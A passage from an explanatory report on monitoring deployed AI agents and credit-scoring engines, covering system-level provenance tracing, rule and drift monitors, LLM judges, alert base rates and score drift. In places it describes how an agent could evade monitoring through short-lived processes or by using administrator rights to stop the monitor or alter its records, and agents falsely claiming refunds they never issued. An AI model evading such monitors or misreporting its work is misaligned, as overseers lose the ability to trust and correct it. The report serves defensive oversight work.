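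Labels can also spread too far. A backup program that opens every file on the server could pick up labels from the agent and pass them to everything it writes. AgentLoupe starts a new label for each independent prompt and lets users exclude noisy paths or set labels to expire. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often it creates false links or misses real ones.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, use a simpler mark, which shows only that a process or file has some connection with a monitored agent. When an event passes influence from *u* to *v*, such as a process *u* writing to a file *v*, the new mark is

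*m′(v) = m(v) or m(u)*

*v* has a mark afterwards if either *u* or *v* had one before. Agent-Warden also marks a parent process when a marked child process ends, even if the parent never used the child's output. Cui and colleagues accept these false links so that the agent can't escape monitoring by working through a short-lived process. On two machines, both versions of their tool reconstructed one planned sequence of events in all 30 runs. Because every run repeated the same sequence, the results show that the tool is consistent, but not how accurate it is on varied work. The tool also misses some faster methods of reading and writing files, and its file marks disappear when the machine restarts.

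### How much does a link prove?

Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, are more cautious about links. ExecWeave keeps what the agent reported separate from what the machine recorded, even after combining both in one graph. When it matches a command in the agent's records to a process, it marks the link as inferred and non-causal. For a command *s*, let *K(s)* be the set of recorded processes that match it within a time window of at most three seconds by default. Then

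*link(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and no link otherwise*

The window closes early if the command finishes or another command follows. If two refund conversations call `returns.py` at the same recorded time and both processes start within the window, ExecWeave finds two candidates for each command and links neither. A tool that chose the nearest process would always produce a link, but it might attribute the process to the wrong conversation, which is usually more harmful to an investigator than a known gap.

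The rule still fails if the monitor has no record of the correct process and one similar process remains, because ExecWeave then links the command to the similar one. Wong and Chen demonstrated this error in a controlled test. They also found that a simpler rule that compared only the program's path did as well as their full method on the same tests.

ExecWeave can miss short processes because its standard collector takes snapshots of the running processes at intervals instead of using eBPF. It caught 18 of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds when it took snapshots every 20 milliseconds, and none when it took them every 500 milliseconds. The collector is meant to run on Windows and macOS as well as Linux. On Linux, the median increase in running time ranged from 62% to 409% across three workloads. These figures apply to the snapshot method, not to eBPF.

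ExecWeave's most useful contribution to a governance layer is that it labels evidence. It grades each finding by its weakest supporting link, and the grade describes how strong the evidence is, not how serious the behaviour is. A finding that the agent leaked a password could therefore be very serious but rely on a guess about which process opened the file.

### The measured overhead

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it. Bao and colleagues later timed both tools on similar tasks, with five runs each, on a different machine with a newer version of Claude Code. The table shows the increase in completion time.

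| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, later test | AgentLoupe without passing labels on | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling software | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Both teams found a modest overhead, but the individual percentages are rough. An agent may make a different number of model calls on each run, and neither team reports how much the times varied. The −0.1% figure would mean monitoring made the computer faster, so it probably reflects random variation. Zheng and colleagues put AgentSight's overhead below 3%, which is true of the average but not of two of the three tasks. The tool's software page, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, lists the same figure as "CPU overhead", although the test measured completion time.

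Passing labels on seems to account for most of AgentLoupe's overhead when the machine is compiling software. In Bao and colleagues' measurements, the overhead rose from about zero to 7.7% once labels were passed on, which suggests the opposite of their claim that compiling minimises it. Compiling involves many system calls and little waiting for a model, so the monitor's work is harder to fit into idle time.

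Cui and colleagues ran a larger test of Agent-Warden, with 90 rounds of starting processes and handling files. Average overhead ranged from 0.2% to 3.5%, depending on the machine and the tool's version. None of these tests covered a customer-service agent handling many conversations at once, so the retailer would need to measure the overhead on its own server.

### Where this approach can't reach

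The retailer can install these monitors only on a machine it controls, so they can't observe an agent that a vendor hosts. They also can't observe a tool that runs elsewhere, even when the retailer hosts the agent. As Wong and Chen explain, local records can show that the agent contacted a remote service but not what the service did internally.

Even on the retailer's own server, some agents are hard to observe. A probe on the standard encryption library captures nothing from an agent that has its own copy of the library built in. According to eunomia-bpf, AgentSight handles this for several command-line agents by finding the copy inside the program, but it can't trace the code editor Cursor through eBPF. On Windows and macOS, AgentSight can read the session files that some agents save. The agents write these files themselves, so the files aren't independent of the agents in the way that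 data collected from the kernel is.

That independence also depends on the agent's permissions. Zheng and colleagues describe the points they observe as "tamper-proof", but this assumes, as Cui and colleagues state, that the agent has not gained control of the kernel. An agent with administrator rights might be able to stop the monitor or alter its records, so the retailer should run the agent under a restricted account.

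System records are most informative for agents that run programs and change files. If the refund agent only calls the model and the payment service, the records will show little more than connections, and the payment ledger is a better source for checking the $100 rule. The records show even less about the credit-scoring engine, which can calculate a score in memory without making a system call that shows how.

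Reading decrypted traffic also creates a privacy problem. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave customers' messages out unless a team opts in, but a probe on the encryption library copies them regardless. eunomia-bpf warns that AgentSight's files can contain prompts, responses, file paths and network addresses, and advises users to treat the files as sensitive. If an outside company hosts the reviewing model, some of this material leaves the retailer's systems again. Agent-Warden avoids much of this exposure by not collecting prompts or replies, but it can't show which customer's request led the agent to open a file.

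## How are an agent's records turned into findings?

The refund agent may produce thousands of traces a day, more than anyone at the retailer has time to read, so the governance layer has to pick out the few that a person should review. It can test each trace against explicit rules, compare the agent's behaviour with its past behaviour, or use a language model to judge each trace. These detectors miss different faults, so combining them often helps.

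### Explicit rules, including rules about order

Suppose the retailer's compliance team ties its $100 rule to orders instead of single refunds: "no refund above $100 without an earlier approval for the same order". With *O* again meaning "now or at some earlier point", the rule for a refund of *a* dollars on order *o* is

*refund(o, a) and a > 100 ⇒ O approval(o)*

A monitor can check this without searching the records each time. It keeps a list of approved orders, which starts empty, and adds an order whenever an approval arrives. When a refund above $100 arrives, the monitor looks for the refunded order on the list and reports a violation if it isn't there. The table shows this procedure applied to six invented events.

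| Event | Record | Approved orders afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approval(58213) | 58213 | |
| 2 | refund(58213, $140) | 58213 | Passes |
| 3 | refund(60177, $95) | 58213 | Passes, below the limit |
| 4 | refund(61002, $130) | 58213 | **Violation** |
| 5 | approval(61002) | 58213, 61002 | Too late for event 4 |
| 6 | refund(58213, $120) | 58213, 61002 | Passes |

The last refund should not have passed. The manager had approved $140 on order 58213, and the agent has now paid out $260. The monitor worked correctly, but the rule lets one approval cover every later refund on the same order. It would also pass two unapproved refunds of $70. A better rule limits the total. If *paid(o)* is everything refunded on an order so far and *approved(o)* is everything that managers have approved for it, then after each refund

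*paid(o) ≤ max(100, approved(o))*

Event 6 now fails because 260 is more than 140, and the second $70 refund fails because 140 is more than 100. The new rule requires the approved amount as well as the approval, so the retailer has to make sure its approval application records the amount.

Rules produce findings that are easy to explain, since the monitor can point to, for example, a refund and its missing approval, but somebody has to think of each fault beforehand. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested eight rules on a simulated support desk with a refund tool. He copied scripted runs that followed the procedure and inserted one fault into each copy, with 50 copies for each of six kinds of fault. The rules caught every fault of four kinds, including all 50 refunds that skipped the eligibility check. They caught none of the invented promises in replies to customers, because no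 rule covered the replies, and none of the cases where the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy.

Mohammadi then tried a ninth rule that fixed the order in which the agent must use its tools. It caught all 50 missed policy lookups and raised no false alarms on the scripted runs. But when a language model ran the support desk, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the first eight rules had passed. Real agents can reach a correct result through several sequences of tool calls, and a rule that allows only one sequence will flag the others.

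### MI9 combines rules with drift detection

The framework in *MI9*, from a model risk team at Barclays, shows how a layer might run rules and statistical checks on one stream of events. It sorts the events into three types:

- **Cognitive events** record steps in the agent's own processing, such as starting a plan, setting a goal or reading from memory.
- **Action events** record contact with the outside world, such as calling a tool or requesting access.
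- **Coordination events** record exchanges with people and other agents, such as escalating a case or starting a subagent.

For the refund agent, planning how to handle a message would be a cognitive event, issuing the refund an action event, and escalating to a manager a coordination event. MI9's adapters get a detailed view from some agent frameworks, but others, including OpenAI's software kit, mainly provide action events, so rules about changes of goal wouldn't work with those frameworks.

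MI9 turns each rule into a finite-state machine, a small program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state when certain events arrive. In its example, the machine waits in an idle state until an agent calls a bank transfer tool, then moves to "pending approval". An approval from a manager within 60 seconds moves it to an accepting state. If none arrives, the machine may report a violation. A rule usually covers fewer than ten events, partly so that people can audit it.

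MI9 keeps one machine for each agent, so if one of the retailer's agents has two transfers pending, the rule must also match transfer numbers. Otherwise, one approval could satisfy the rule for both. *MI9* also claims that records arriving too late can cause missed violations but never false ones. That can't be true for a rule that waits for an approval, because if the manager approves in time but the record arrives after the deadline, the machine will report a violation that never happened.

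Drift detection covers changes that break no rule. MI9 builds a separate baseline of normal behaviour for each goal, because an agent that handles refunds should behave differently from one that writes reports. It compares the mix of recent events with the baseline by Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* holds the baseline shares, *Q* the recent shares and *M* the average of the two, then

*JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)*

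The divergence is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose the refund agent's tool calls are normally 50% order lookups, 20% approval requests and 30% refunds, but this week they are 50%, 5% and 45%. The divergence is about 0.046. To interpret that figure, the retailer needs to know how much it varies in an ordinary week. For measurements such as response times, MI9 uses the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks old and new values together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher.

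Even a clear statistical change doesn't show that anything is wrong. Approval requests might have fallen because the agent has started skipping them, or because a sale led to hundreds of returns of items too cheap to need approval. MI9 therefore treats drift as a reason to look more closely, not as a violation.

The evaluation of MI9 used 1,033 synthetic scenarios and no live agents. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, produced the governance logs and scored the results. MI9 had a detection rate of 99.81%, against 93.98% for OpenTelemetry combined with a policy engine and 68.52% for a similar combination with LangSmith, a commercial tracing product. Neither alternative received the cognitive events, so the comparison favoured MI9. The reported "false positive rate" is the share of alerts that were false, not the share of harmless cases that triggered one, and about two-thirds of the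 scenarios contained an attack. It therefore can't predict how many false alarms a retailer would get when nearly every refund is legitimate. The evaluation compares what the three designs should catch in theory, and it didn't measure overhead or test the framework against anyone trying to evade it.

Little other research fills this gap. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, and only 14 dealt mainly with whether behaviour stays acceptable over time.

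### A statistical monitor has to learn each agent separately

Statistical methods can also be used to look for failures within a single run, and the evidence for this use is better. For *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) collected 25 datasets containing 2,823 runs of three locally run models from the Qwen and Llama families, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper describes 770 of the runs as live agents using real tools in one passage, but describes all of them that way in another. Dubey caused most of the failures deliberately, for example by making a tool return corrupted data.

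His main monitor uses three signals from each step: the text that the step produced, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and details of the action, such as the tool, the delay and any error. It learns from healthy runs only. A small neural network predicts the next step's signals, and the monitor measures how far the real ones differ from the prediction. It then adds up these surprises in a running total

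*S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − κ)*

where *z(t)* is the standardised surprise at step *t* and *κ* is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose the refund agent keeps repeating an order lookup in slightly different ways, and the surprises are 0.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2. With an allowance of 0.5, the total goes from 0 to 0.4, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.2. A threshold of 2 sets off an alarm at the fifth step, although no single step was very unusual.

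Dubey reports many of his results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. If two failed runs score 9 and 4, and three healthy runs score 2, 3 and 6, the failed run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect monitor gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

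When Dubey calibrated the monitor on a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model doing the same tasks with the same tools, its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After he recalibrated it on healthy runs of the Llama model, the AUROC rose to 0.885, so the monitor could detect the failures but needed a baseline from the same model. Recalibration doesn't always work, though. On a smaller Qwen model, the AUROC was only 0.556 even with that model's own baseline.

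A statistical baseline applies to only one deployment, even if a vendor advertises its product as working with any agent. That claim may be true of the connectors, which can read many formats. Dubey found that the baseline has to come from the same model settings, tools and response times as the live system. Fitting his monitor takes under two seconds, so most of the work is gathering runs that someone has confirmed to be healthy. If the refund agent is already skipping approvals while these runs are gathered, the monitor will treat skipped approvals as normal. The retailer would need a new baseline after each significant change, and should ask a vendor how the layer works until that baseline is ready.

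A monitor with a good AUROC can also detect failures poorly at the threshold a team uses. On a collection of 1,882 agent runs from another project, Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. Most of those failures ended within three steps, which left little time for the running total to build up.

The monitor's detection rate also varied widely with the kind of failure. Across nine sets of runs, it caught between 48% and 100% of loops, but no more than 20% of cases in which a tool returned the wrong document. In 30 runs where Dubey caused no failure, 11 failed anyway, and the monitor ranked those failures no better than chance. It caught one of three fabricated figures. A five-line check for missing answers caught all seven runs that had stopped without giving one.

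Elsewhere in the study, two simple checks did better than the statistical monitor. One recalculated a run's total from the tool results, and the other confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms on the same runs. The checks also caught all 110 failures on the Llama model without adjustment, although only ten healthy runs were available to test for false alarms. They can't replace a statistical monitor everywhere, because they depend on knowing what a correct run must contain. Neither method can detect a wrong but plausible number without an outside source to compare it with.

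Dubey also used the findings to try to repair 55 incorrect runs. He returned each run to an earlier step and told the agent which check had failed. This fixed 45% of them, compared with 16% when he reran them without a hint. A layer used this way is no longer passive. The method would help the refund agent only before it had paid the customer.

### Language models as judges

A language model can look for faults that are hard to write as rules, such as a rude reply or a promise that the retailer never authorised. The layer gives the model a trace and instructions, and the model returns a verdict with reasons. How well this works depends heavily on what the trace contains.

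Mohammadi measured this by giving judges both the faulty runs and the correct runs he had made them from. A judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of faults, depending on the kind, even when the fault had left the reply unchanged. It couldn't have detected those faults, because it received the same text for the correct runs, which it flagged just as often. When the same model read every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. A smaller model flagged 397 of all 400 runs, including 99% of the faults, so its flags would have been useless to the retailer for telling faulty runs from correct ones.

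The difference between the flag rates for faulty and correct traces is a better measure than the detection rate alone. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used it to test six judges on 416 faulty traces from agents working with simulated health records. The judges flagged 56% of the correct traces when they read only the final answer. When they read the full trace, they flagged 6%, and the difference reached 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The records system's responses contributed most, raising the difference by 0.39 over the agent's actions alone. The retailer would have to turn on recording of tool results to give a judge this evidence.

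Showing the judges the agent's reasoning didn't improve their performance overall, and it made them worse at detecting when the agent had misreported a value. Ghafouri also read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts on faulty traces. In nine, the judge had identified that a reported value contradicted the record but passed the trace anyway.

Judges have particular trouble recognising when an agent's confident claim to have finished a task is false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, including some in which the agent announced a refund that it had never issued. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence, and none had an AUROC above 0.65 at telling these false claims from real successes, even with a full description of the task. Simple text classifiers trained on labelled examples reached 0.83. Mohammadi's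 best judge had a similar weakness. It caught an invented voucher in all eight cases but only one of 42 other invented promises, which included a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the trace. For refunds, the retailer can replace the judge with a rule that compares the agent's claim with the payment ledger.

Long traces cause judges to make further errors. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, tested judges on 148 traces in which people had marked 841 errors. When GPT-5.4 read whole traces, it got both the place and the type right for 14.6% of the errors it reported on research tasks, and for 1.4% on longer programming tasks. When the same model assessed spans separately within the team's own framework, the figures rose to about 62% and 64%. The team works for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software,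 so an independent test would be useful. The figures also don't measure how many real errors the judge missed.

Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2025 and earlier, and newer judges may do better. But the retailer can't assume that a published error rate will hold for its own agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues mathematically that a judge's error rates can depend on the traces it reads, so they generally don't carry over between agents. Changes in the judge's own software can also affect its error rates. When Mohammadi reran his reply-only judge on a newer version of the program that hosts the model, with a slightly different output format, the number of flags on the same 100 correct runs fell from 33 to 23. A check showed that the new format hadn't caused the drop.

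Combining a judge with rules seems more useful than adding more judges. In Ghafouri's test, a rule-based checker caught 71% of faults and a majority of the six judges caught 87%, but together they caught 97%. The checker found every skipped laboratory test but missed every wrong medical code, which the judges recognised easily. Pooling all six judges raised the difference in flag rates only from 0.81 for the best single judge to 0.85, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Ghafouri chose the correct traces partly because they passed the checker, so her test can't measure how many false alarms the combination would raise in normal use.

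### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alerts

Harmful actions are usually rare, so even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That produces 95 real alerts and 9,999 false ones a day, so only about 0.9% of the alerts are real.

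In general, if a share *p* of actions is harmful, the detector catches a share *d* of them, and it flags a share *f* of harmless actions, then

*share of alerts that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)*

Ghafouri calculated that 25% of her strongest judge's warnings would be real if 1% of traces contained a fault, and 63% would be real if 5% did. In the company's case, harmful actions are a hundred times rarer than faults in the 1% example.

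The company could add a second stage that examines only the alerts. The table assumes that a person spends two minutes on each remaining alert. The third row uses the error rates that Dubey measured for a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge, which caught 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy runs. The last row applies the original detector only to refunds, assuming that they make up 20,000 of the daily actions and 90 of the 100 harmful ones.

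| Arrangement | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
| Second stage that keeps 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | 86 | 500 | 15% | 20 hours |
| Second stage with Dubey's measured rates | 52 | 520 | 9% | 19 hours |
| Detector applied to refunds only | 86 | 199 | 30% | 9.5 hours |

A second stage cuts the number of full-time reviewers needed from about 42 to two or three, but at Dubey's rates it would also discard 43 of the 95 real alerts. The calculation assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently. If both stages wrongly flag the same unusual but legitimate refunds, more false alerts will get through. A second detector of a different kind from the first is therefore a better choice. In Dubey's study, the judge caught every case in which the agent had drifted from its goal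 but only 18% of cases with corrupted data, while the statistical monitor caught all the corrupted-data cases.

Narrowing the detector's scope to refunds worked best in this example because harmful actions are more common among refunds than among all actions, but the detector never examines the ten harmful actions that are not refunds.

The company could also look for a more precise detector, but it would struggle to prove it had found one. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless actions. To show this with reasonable confidence, the company would need to test it on more than 30,000 harmless actions without a false alarm. Mohammadi's best judge raised none in 100 correct runs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

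### Triage and human review

Triage means sorting alerts by urgency before anyone investigates them. The layer first merges alerts about the same event, so that a rule and a judge that both flag one refund don't create two cases. It can then rank the cases by expected loss. A $5,000 refund with a 10% chance of being improper has an expected loss of $500, so it should come before a $140 refund with a 90% chance, which has an expected loss of $126. The retailer might also move a case up the list if it can still cancel the payment that day.

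A reviewer then compares the trace with the payment ledger, the approval and the policy that applied at the time. She may confirm the violation, dismiss the alert, or find the records inconclusive. A confirmed violation becomes a finding, and someone has to be responsible for acting on it. Dismissed alerts are also useful, because a rule that produces twenty of them in a row probably needs changing.

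Reviewers can handle only so many cases a day, so detectors should be compared by how many real faults they find within that limit. Advani compared his text classifiers with judges at the same number of flagged runs, and the classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best judge. He recommends calibrating cheap detectors like these for each type of work, then using them to decide what people review first.

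Reviewers who see only alerts will never learn what the detectors miss. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends auditing a random sample in which each trace has a known chance of selection. The retailer could check one in ten unflagged refunds above $100 and one in a thousand of the smaller ones. Each fault in the first sample would represent about ten in the records, and each fault in the second about a thousand. Sampling works poorly for very rare faults. At the company with a million actions a day, the detector misses five harmful actions among the roughly 990,000 it doesn't flag, and a random sample of 500 of those would almost certainly contain none of the five. To estimate how often its detector misses such faults, the company would have to insert known faults into copies of real traces, as Mohammadi and Ghafouri did.

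## How is a scoring or decision engine checked over time?

Even applicants with excellent prospects sometimes default (fail to repay), so the governance layer has to evaluate the retailer's credit engine by comparing whole months of decisions. Suppose the engine estimates each applicant's probability of default, and the retailer approves everyone below 10%. For each application, the layer can store the inputs (such as income, debts and recent credit enquiries), the estimated probability, the decision and, much later, whether the customer repaid. Comparing these four records often narrows down the cause of a change.

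| What changes | What stays the same | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, scores and approval rate | Repayment at each score | Different people are applying |
| Scores and approval rate | Inputs | Someone changed the engine |
| Approval rate | Inputs and scores | Someone changed the 10% limit or another rule |
| Repayment at each score | Inputs, scores and approval rate | Similar people now repay more or less often |

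In practice, the population can change and the data can become faulty at the same time, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with such cases.

### Who applies, and who repays

Statisticians write P(X) for the distribution of the inputs and P(Y | X) for the probability of an outcome given those inputs. *Model Monitoring* (Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich, 2025), a paper on insurance pricing, calls a change in P(X) alone "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y | X) "real concept drift". Other writers use "data drift" for either one, so a retailer whose vendor promises to detect data drift should ask which one the vendor means.

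If the retailer starts advertising to students, its applicants will become younger and have shorter credit histories. This is virtual drift as long as a student with a given income and history repays as often as before. The engine may still perform worse. Brauer and colleagues point out that a model can be poor at judging people who were rare in its training data, and that these errors matter more once such people apply in large numbers.

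Concept drift is harder to detect. Suppose rents rise sharply, and households with the same incomes and credit histories as last year's now miss more payments. The engine receives the same inputs and produces the same scores. It gives a group of customers an average default probability of 5%, but 8% of them default. The monitoring layer cannot detect this problem by analysing only the inputs, scores and approval rate.

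Monitors that use only a model's inputs and predictions can't detect a change in outcomes alone. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, demonstrated this with 1.37 million loans that the US lender Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. He trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and applied four such monitors to later years. In one test he reversed the recorded repayment outcome for up to a quarter of the loans and left the applicants' data unchanged. None of the monitors' readings changed, because the monitors never use the outcomes. The test therefore confirms that his software works as intended but adds no new evidence about lending. In a simulation for *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. The input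 monitors raised occasional alarms both before and after the drift began.

### The population stability index

Credit analysts usually look for a change in applicants with the population stability index (PSI). They divide scores into bands, record what share of applicants fell into each band when the model was new, and compare those baseline shares with the current ones:

*PSI = Σ (actual share − baseline share) × ln(actual share / baseline share)*

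Suppose the retailer chose four bands that each held 25% of applicants, and this month they hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

| Score band | Baseline | Actual | Difference | ln(actual / baseline) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Lowest risk | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
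| **PSI** | | | | | **0.228** |

The index is about 0.23. It would also be 0.23 if the shares were reversed and most applicants had become safer, so the analyst has to look at the bands as well as the total. She can also calculate the index for each input, which helps her detect two changes that cancel out in the scores.

Analysts usually treat a value below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and anything higher as a substantial change, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives 0.2 as the usual alarm level in financial services. The retailer's 0.23 is therefore a small change under the first convention but high enough to raise an alarm under the second.

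These limits are conventions that don't account for how much the index varies by chance, which depends on the number of applicants and bands. With 100 applicants and ten equal bands, the index would exceed 0.1 more than a third of the time even if the population had not changed. With 10,000 applicants in the same bands, chance would rarely push it above 0.002. An analyst can find a proper limit by simulating thousands of random samples of the current size from the baseline shares, calculating the index for each, and taking the value that only 5% of them exceed.

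A proper test creates the opposite problem, because large samples make trivial changes statistically significant. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, with a p-value of 0.15%. They suggest also reporting the overlap between the two distributions, calculated by taking the smaller of the two shares in each band and adding them up. For the retailer, the overlap is 25 + 25 + 20 + 10 = 80%, which a manager can understand without knowing statistics.

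None of these measures shows why the applicants look different. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. In their example, a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for advertising purposes. This adds an enquiry to every applicant's record, so applicants look riskier even though their ability to repay has not changed.

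The index is also a poor guide to harm. In Solozobov's data, the PSI of the scores was 1.03 in 2013, when 16% of loans defaulted, and 0.82 in 2017, when 27% did. His combined alarm reached its highest level in 2011 and stayed there, because he kept comparing each year with 2008. When he added heavy random noise to the 2013 applicants' incomes and debts, the PSI of the scores rose only from 1.03 to 1.21. He argues that the raw values can still separate such damage from ordinary change, but he had an undamaged copy of the 2013 data to compare with, and a lender wouldn't have one. The retailer could compare each month with the previous few months to catch sudden faults, and also with the original baseline to catch slow changes that a moving baseline would miss.

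### Outcomes arrive late, and only for approved customers

Once customers have repaid or defaulted, the retailer can compare the engine's predictions with what happened, which bank supervisors call outcomes analysis. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, 100 new customers have an average default probability of 5%, so about five should default within 12 months. But even if the engine were exactly right, nine or more would default about 6% of the time, so the retailer needs far more than 100 customers to detect a moderate error.

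Waiting for outcomes delays the protection these checks can offer. Solozobov puts the delay for consumer credit at 12 to 36 months. In the simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, an alarm based on precision went off soon after the deterioration began if outcomes were available immediately. It lagged when outcomes took a week, and with realistic delays of months or years it never went off before the simulation ended.

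The retailer can get an earlier indication from first instalments. If 2% of January's customers missed their first payment and 4% of June's did, something has probably changed. The retailer has to compare customers at the same point in their repayment plans, because a default can become certain after a few missed payments, while full repayment isn't certain until the last instalment. Among recent customers, the outcomes that are already final will therefore include a higher share of defaults than the whole group eventually will.

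Refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so waiting doesn't reveal whether they would have. Suppose 10,000 people apply, the retailer approves 6,000, and 300 of those default. The retailer knows that 5% of approved customers defaulted, but not how many of the 4,000 refused applicants would have. The default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 3%, if none of them would have defaulted, to 43%, if all of them would have. The engine might have started refusing thousands of reliable people, perhaps recent immigrants with short credit histories, and its repayment figures would still look excellent. Solozobov's Lending Club data have the same gap, because they contain only accepted loans.

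Analysts sometimes fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants with reject inference, which assigns likely outcomes based on similar approved applicants. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) cites one such method, which trains a model partly on its own predictions about refused applicants. These predictions can be wrong if refused and approved applicants differ in ways the data don't show.

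Approving a small random sample of refused applicants gives better evidence. If the retailer approved 200 of the 4,000 and 40 of them failed to repay $300 each, the experiment would cost $12,000 before counting any profit on the other 160. It would also put some customers into debt they couldn't repay, so the retailer would probably restrict the sample to people just above the 10% limit. The experiment changes real decisions, so a governance layer that only observes can't run it.

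### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

An analyst can use the engine's own probabilities to provisionally estimate its performance. Suppose the retailer approves three customers with default probabilities of 2%, 4% and 9%. If those probabilities are right, the expected number who repay is 0.98 + 0.96 + 0.91 = 2.85, or 95% of the three. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) extends this idea to other measures of performance. CBPE works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 4% of customers given a 4% default probability do default. The analyst can correct poor calibration using older cases with known outcomes.

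That correction may stop working when different people apply. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, propose a remedy called PAPE, for "probabilistic adaptive performance estimation":

1. Combine older customers, whose outcomes are known, with this month's, whose outcomes are not.
2. Train a small model to tell the two groups apart. For each older customer, it gives a probability *h* of belonging to this month's group.
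3. Give each older customer the weight *w = (number of older customers / number of new ones) × h / (1 − h)*. If the groups are the same size and *h* is 0.75, the weight is 3, so this customer counts three times.
4. Recalibrate the engine's scores on the weighted older customers, and use the corrected scores to estimate this month's performance.

The retailer doesn't have to change the engine for any of this, because the layer needs only its inputs and outputs.

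Białek and colleagues tested the method on 959 combinations of models and US census data, for tasks such as predicting whether a person's income was high. They compared estimated with actual accuracy on batches of 2,000 people and expressed the error as a multiple of the random variation expected between batches of that size. The average error was 0.97 for PAPE, 1.08 for CBPE and 1.62 for assuming that accuracy had stayed the same. Assuming no change would produce an error of about 0.8 by chance even for a perfectly stable model, so PAPE came close to the best possible result. When accuracy had changed only slightly, assuming no change was good enough. None of the tasks involved lending, and three of the four researchers work for NannyML, which makes monitoring software.

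The method assumes that P(Y | X) has not changed, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes as a common assumption of such methods. Higher rents would change that relationship. If the engine predicts that 95% of approved customers will repay but only 92% now do, the estimate stays at 95%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that CBPE typically overestimates performance in this case, which is when the retailer most needs a warning. PAPE also can't estimate performance for new customers unlike anyone in the older data. In lending, the older customers are all people the retailer approved, so neither method can show whether it was right to refuse other applicants.

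These estimates are still useful for judging whether a change in applicants is likely to matter. The retailer should record each one and compare it with the real result a year later. If the estimates are repeatedly too high, repayment behaviour has probably changed.

### Drift in a US veterans' risk score

The best recent evidence about a deployed scoring model comes from medicine. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate a patient's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. The study recalculated the score for every veteran in primary care each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared it with what had happened by the following March, using 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million people. Outcomes were available for everyone, so the study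 avoids the problem of missing outcomes for refused applicants.

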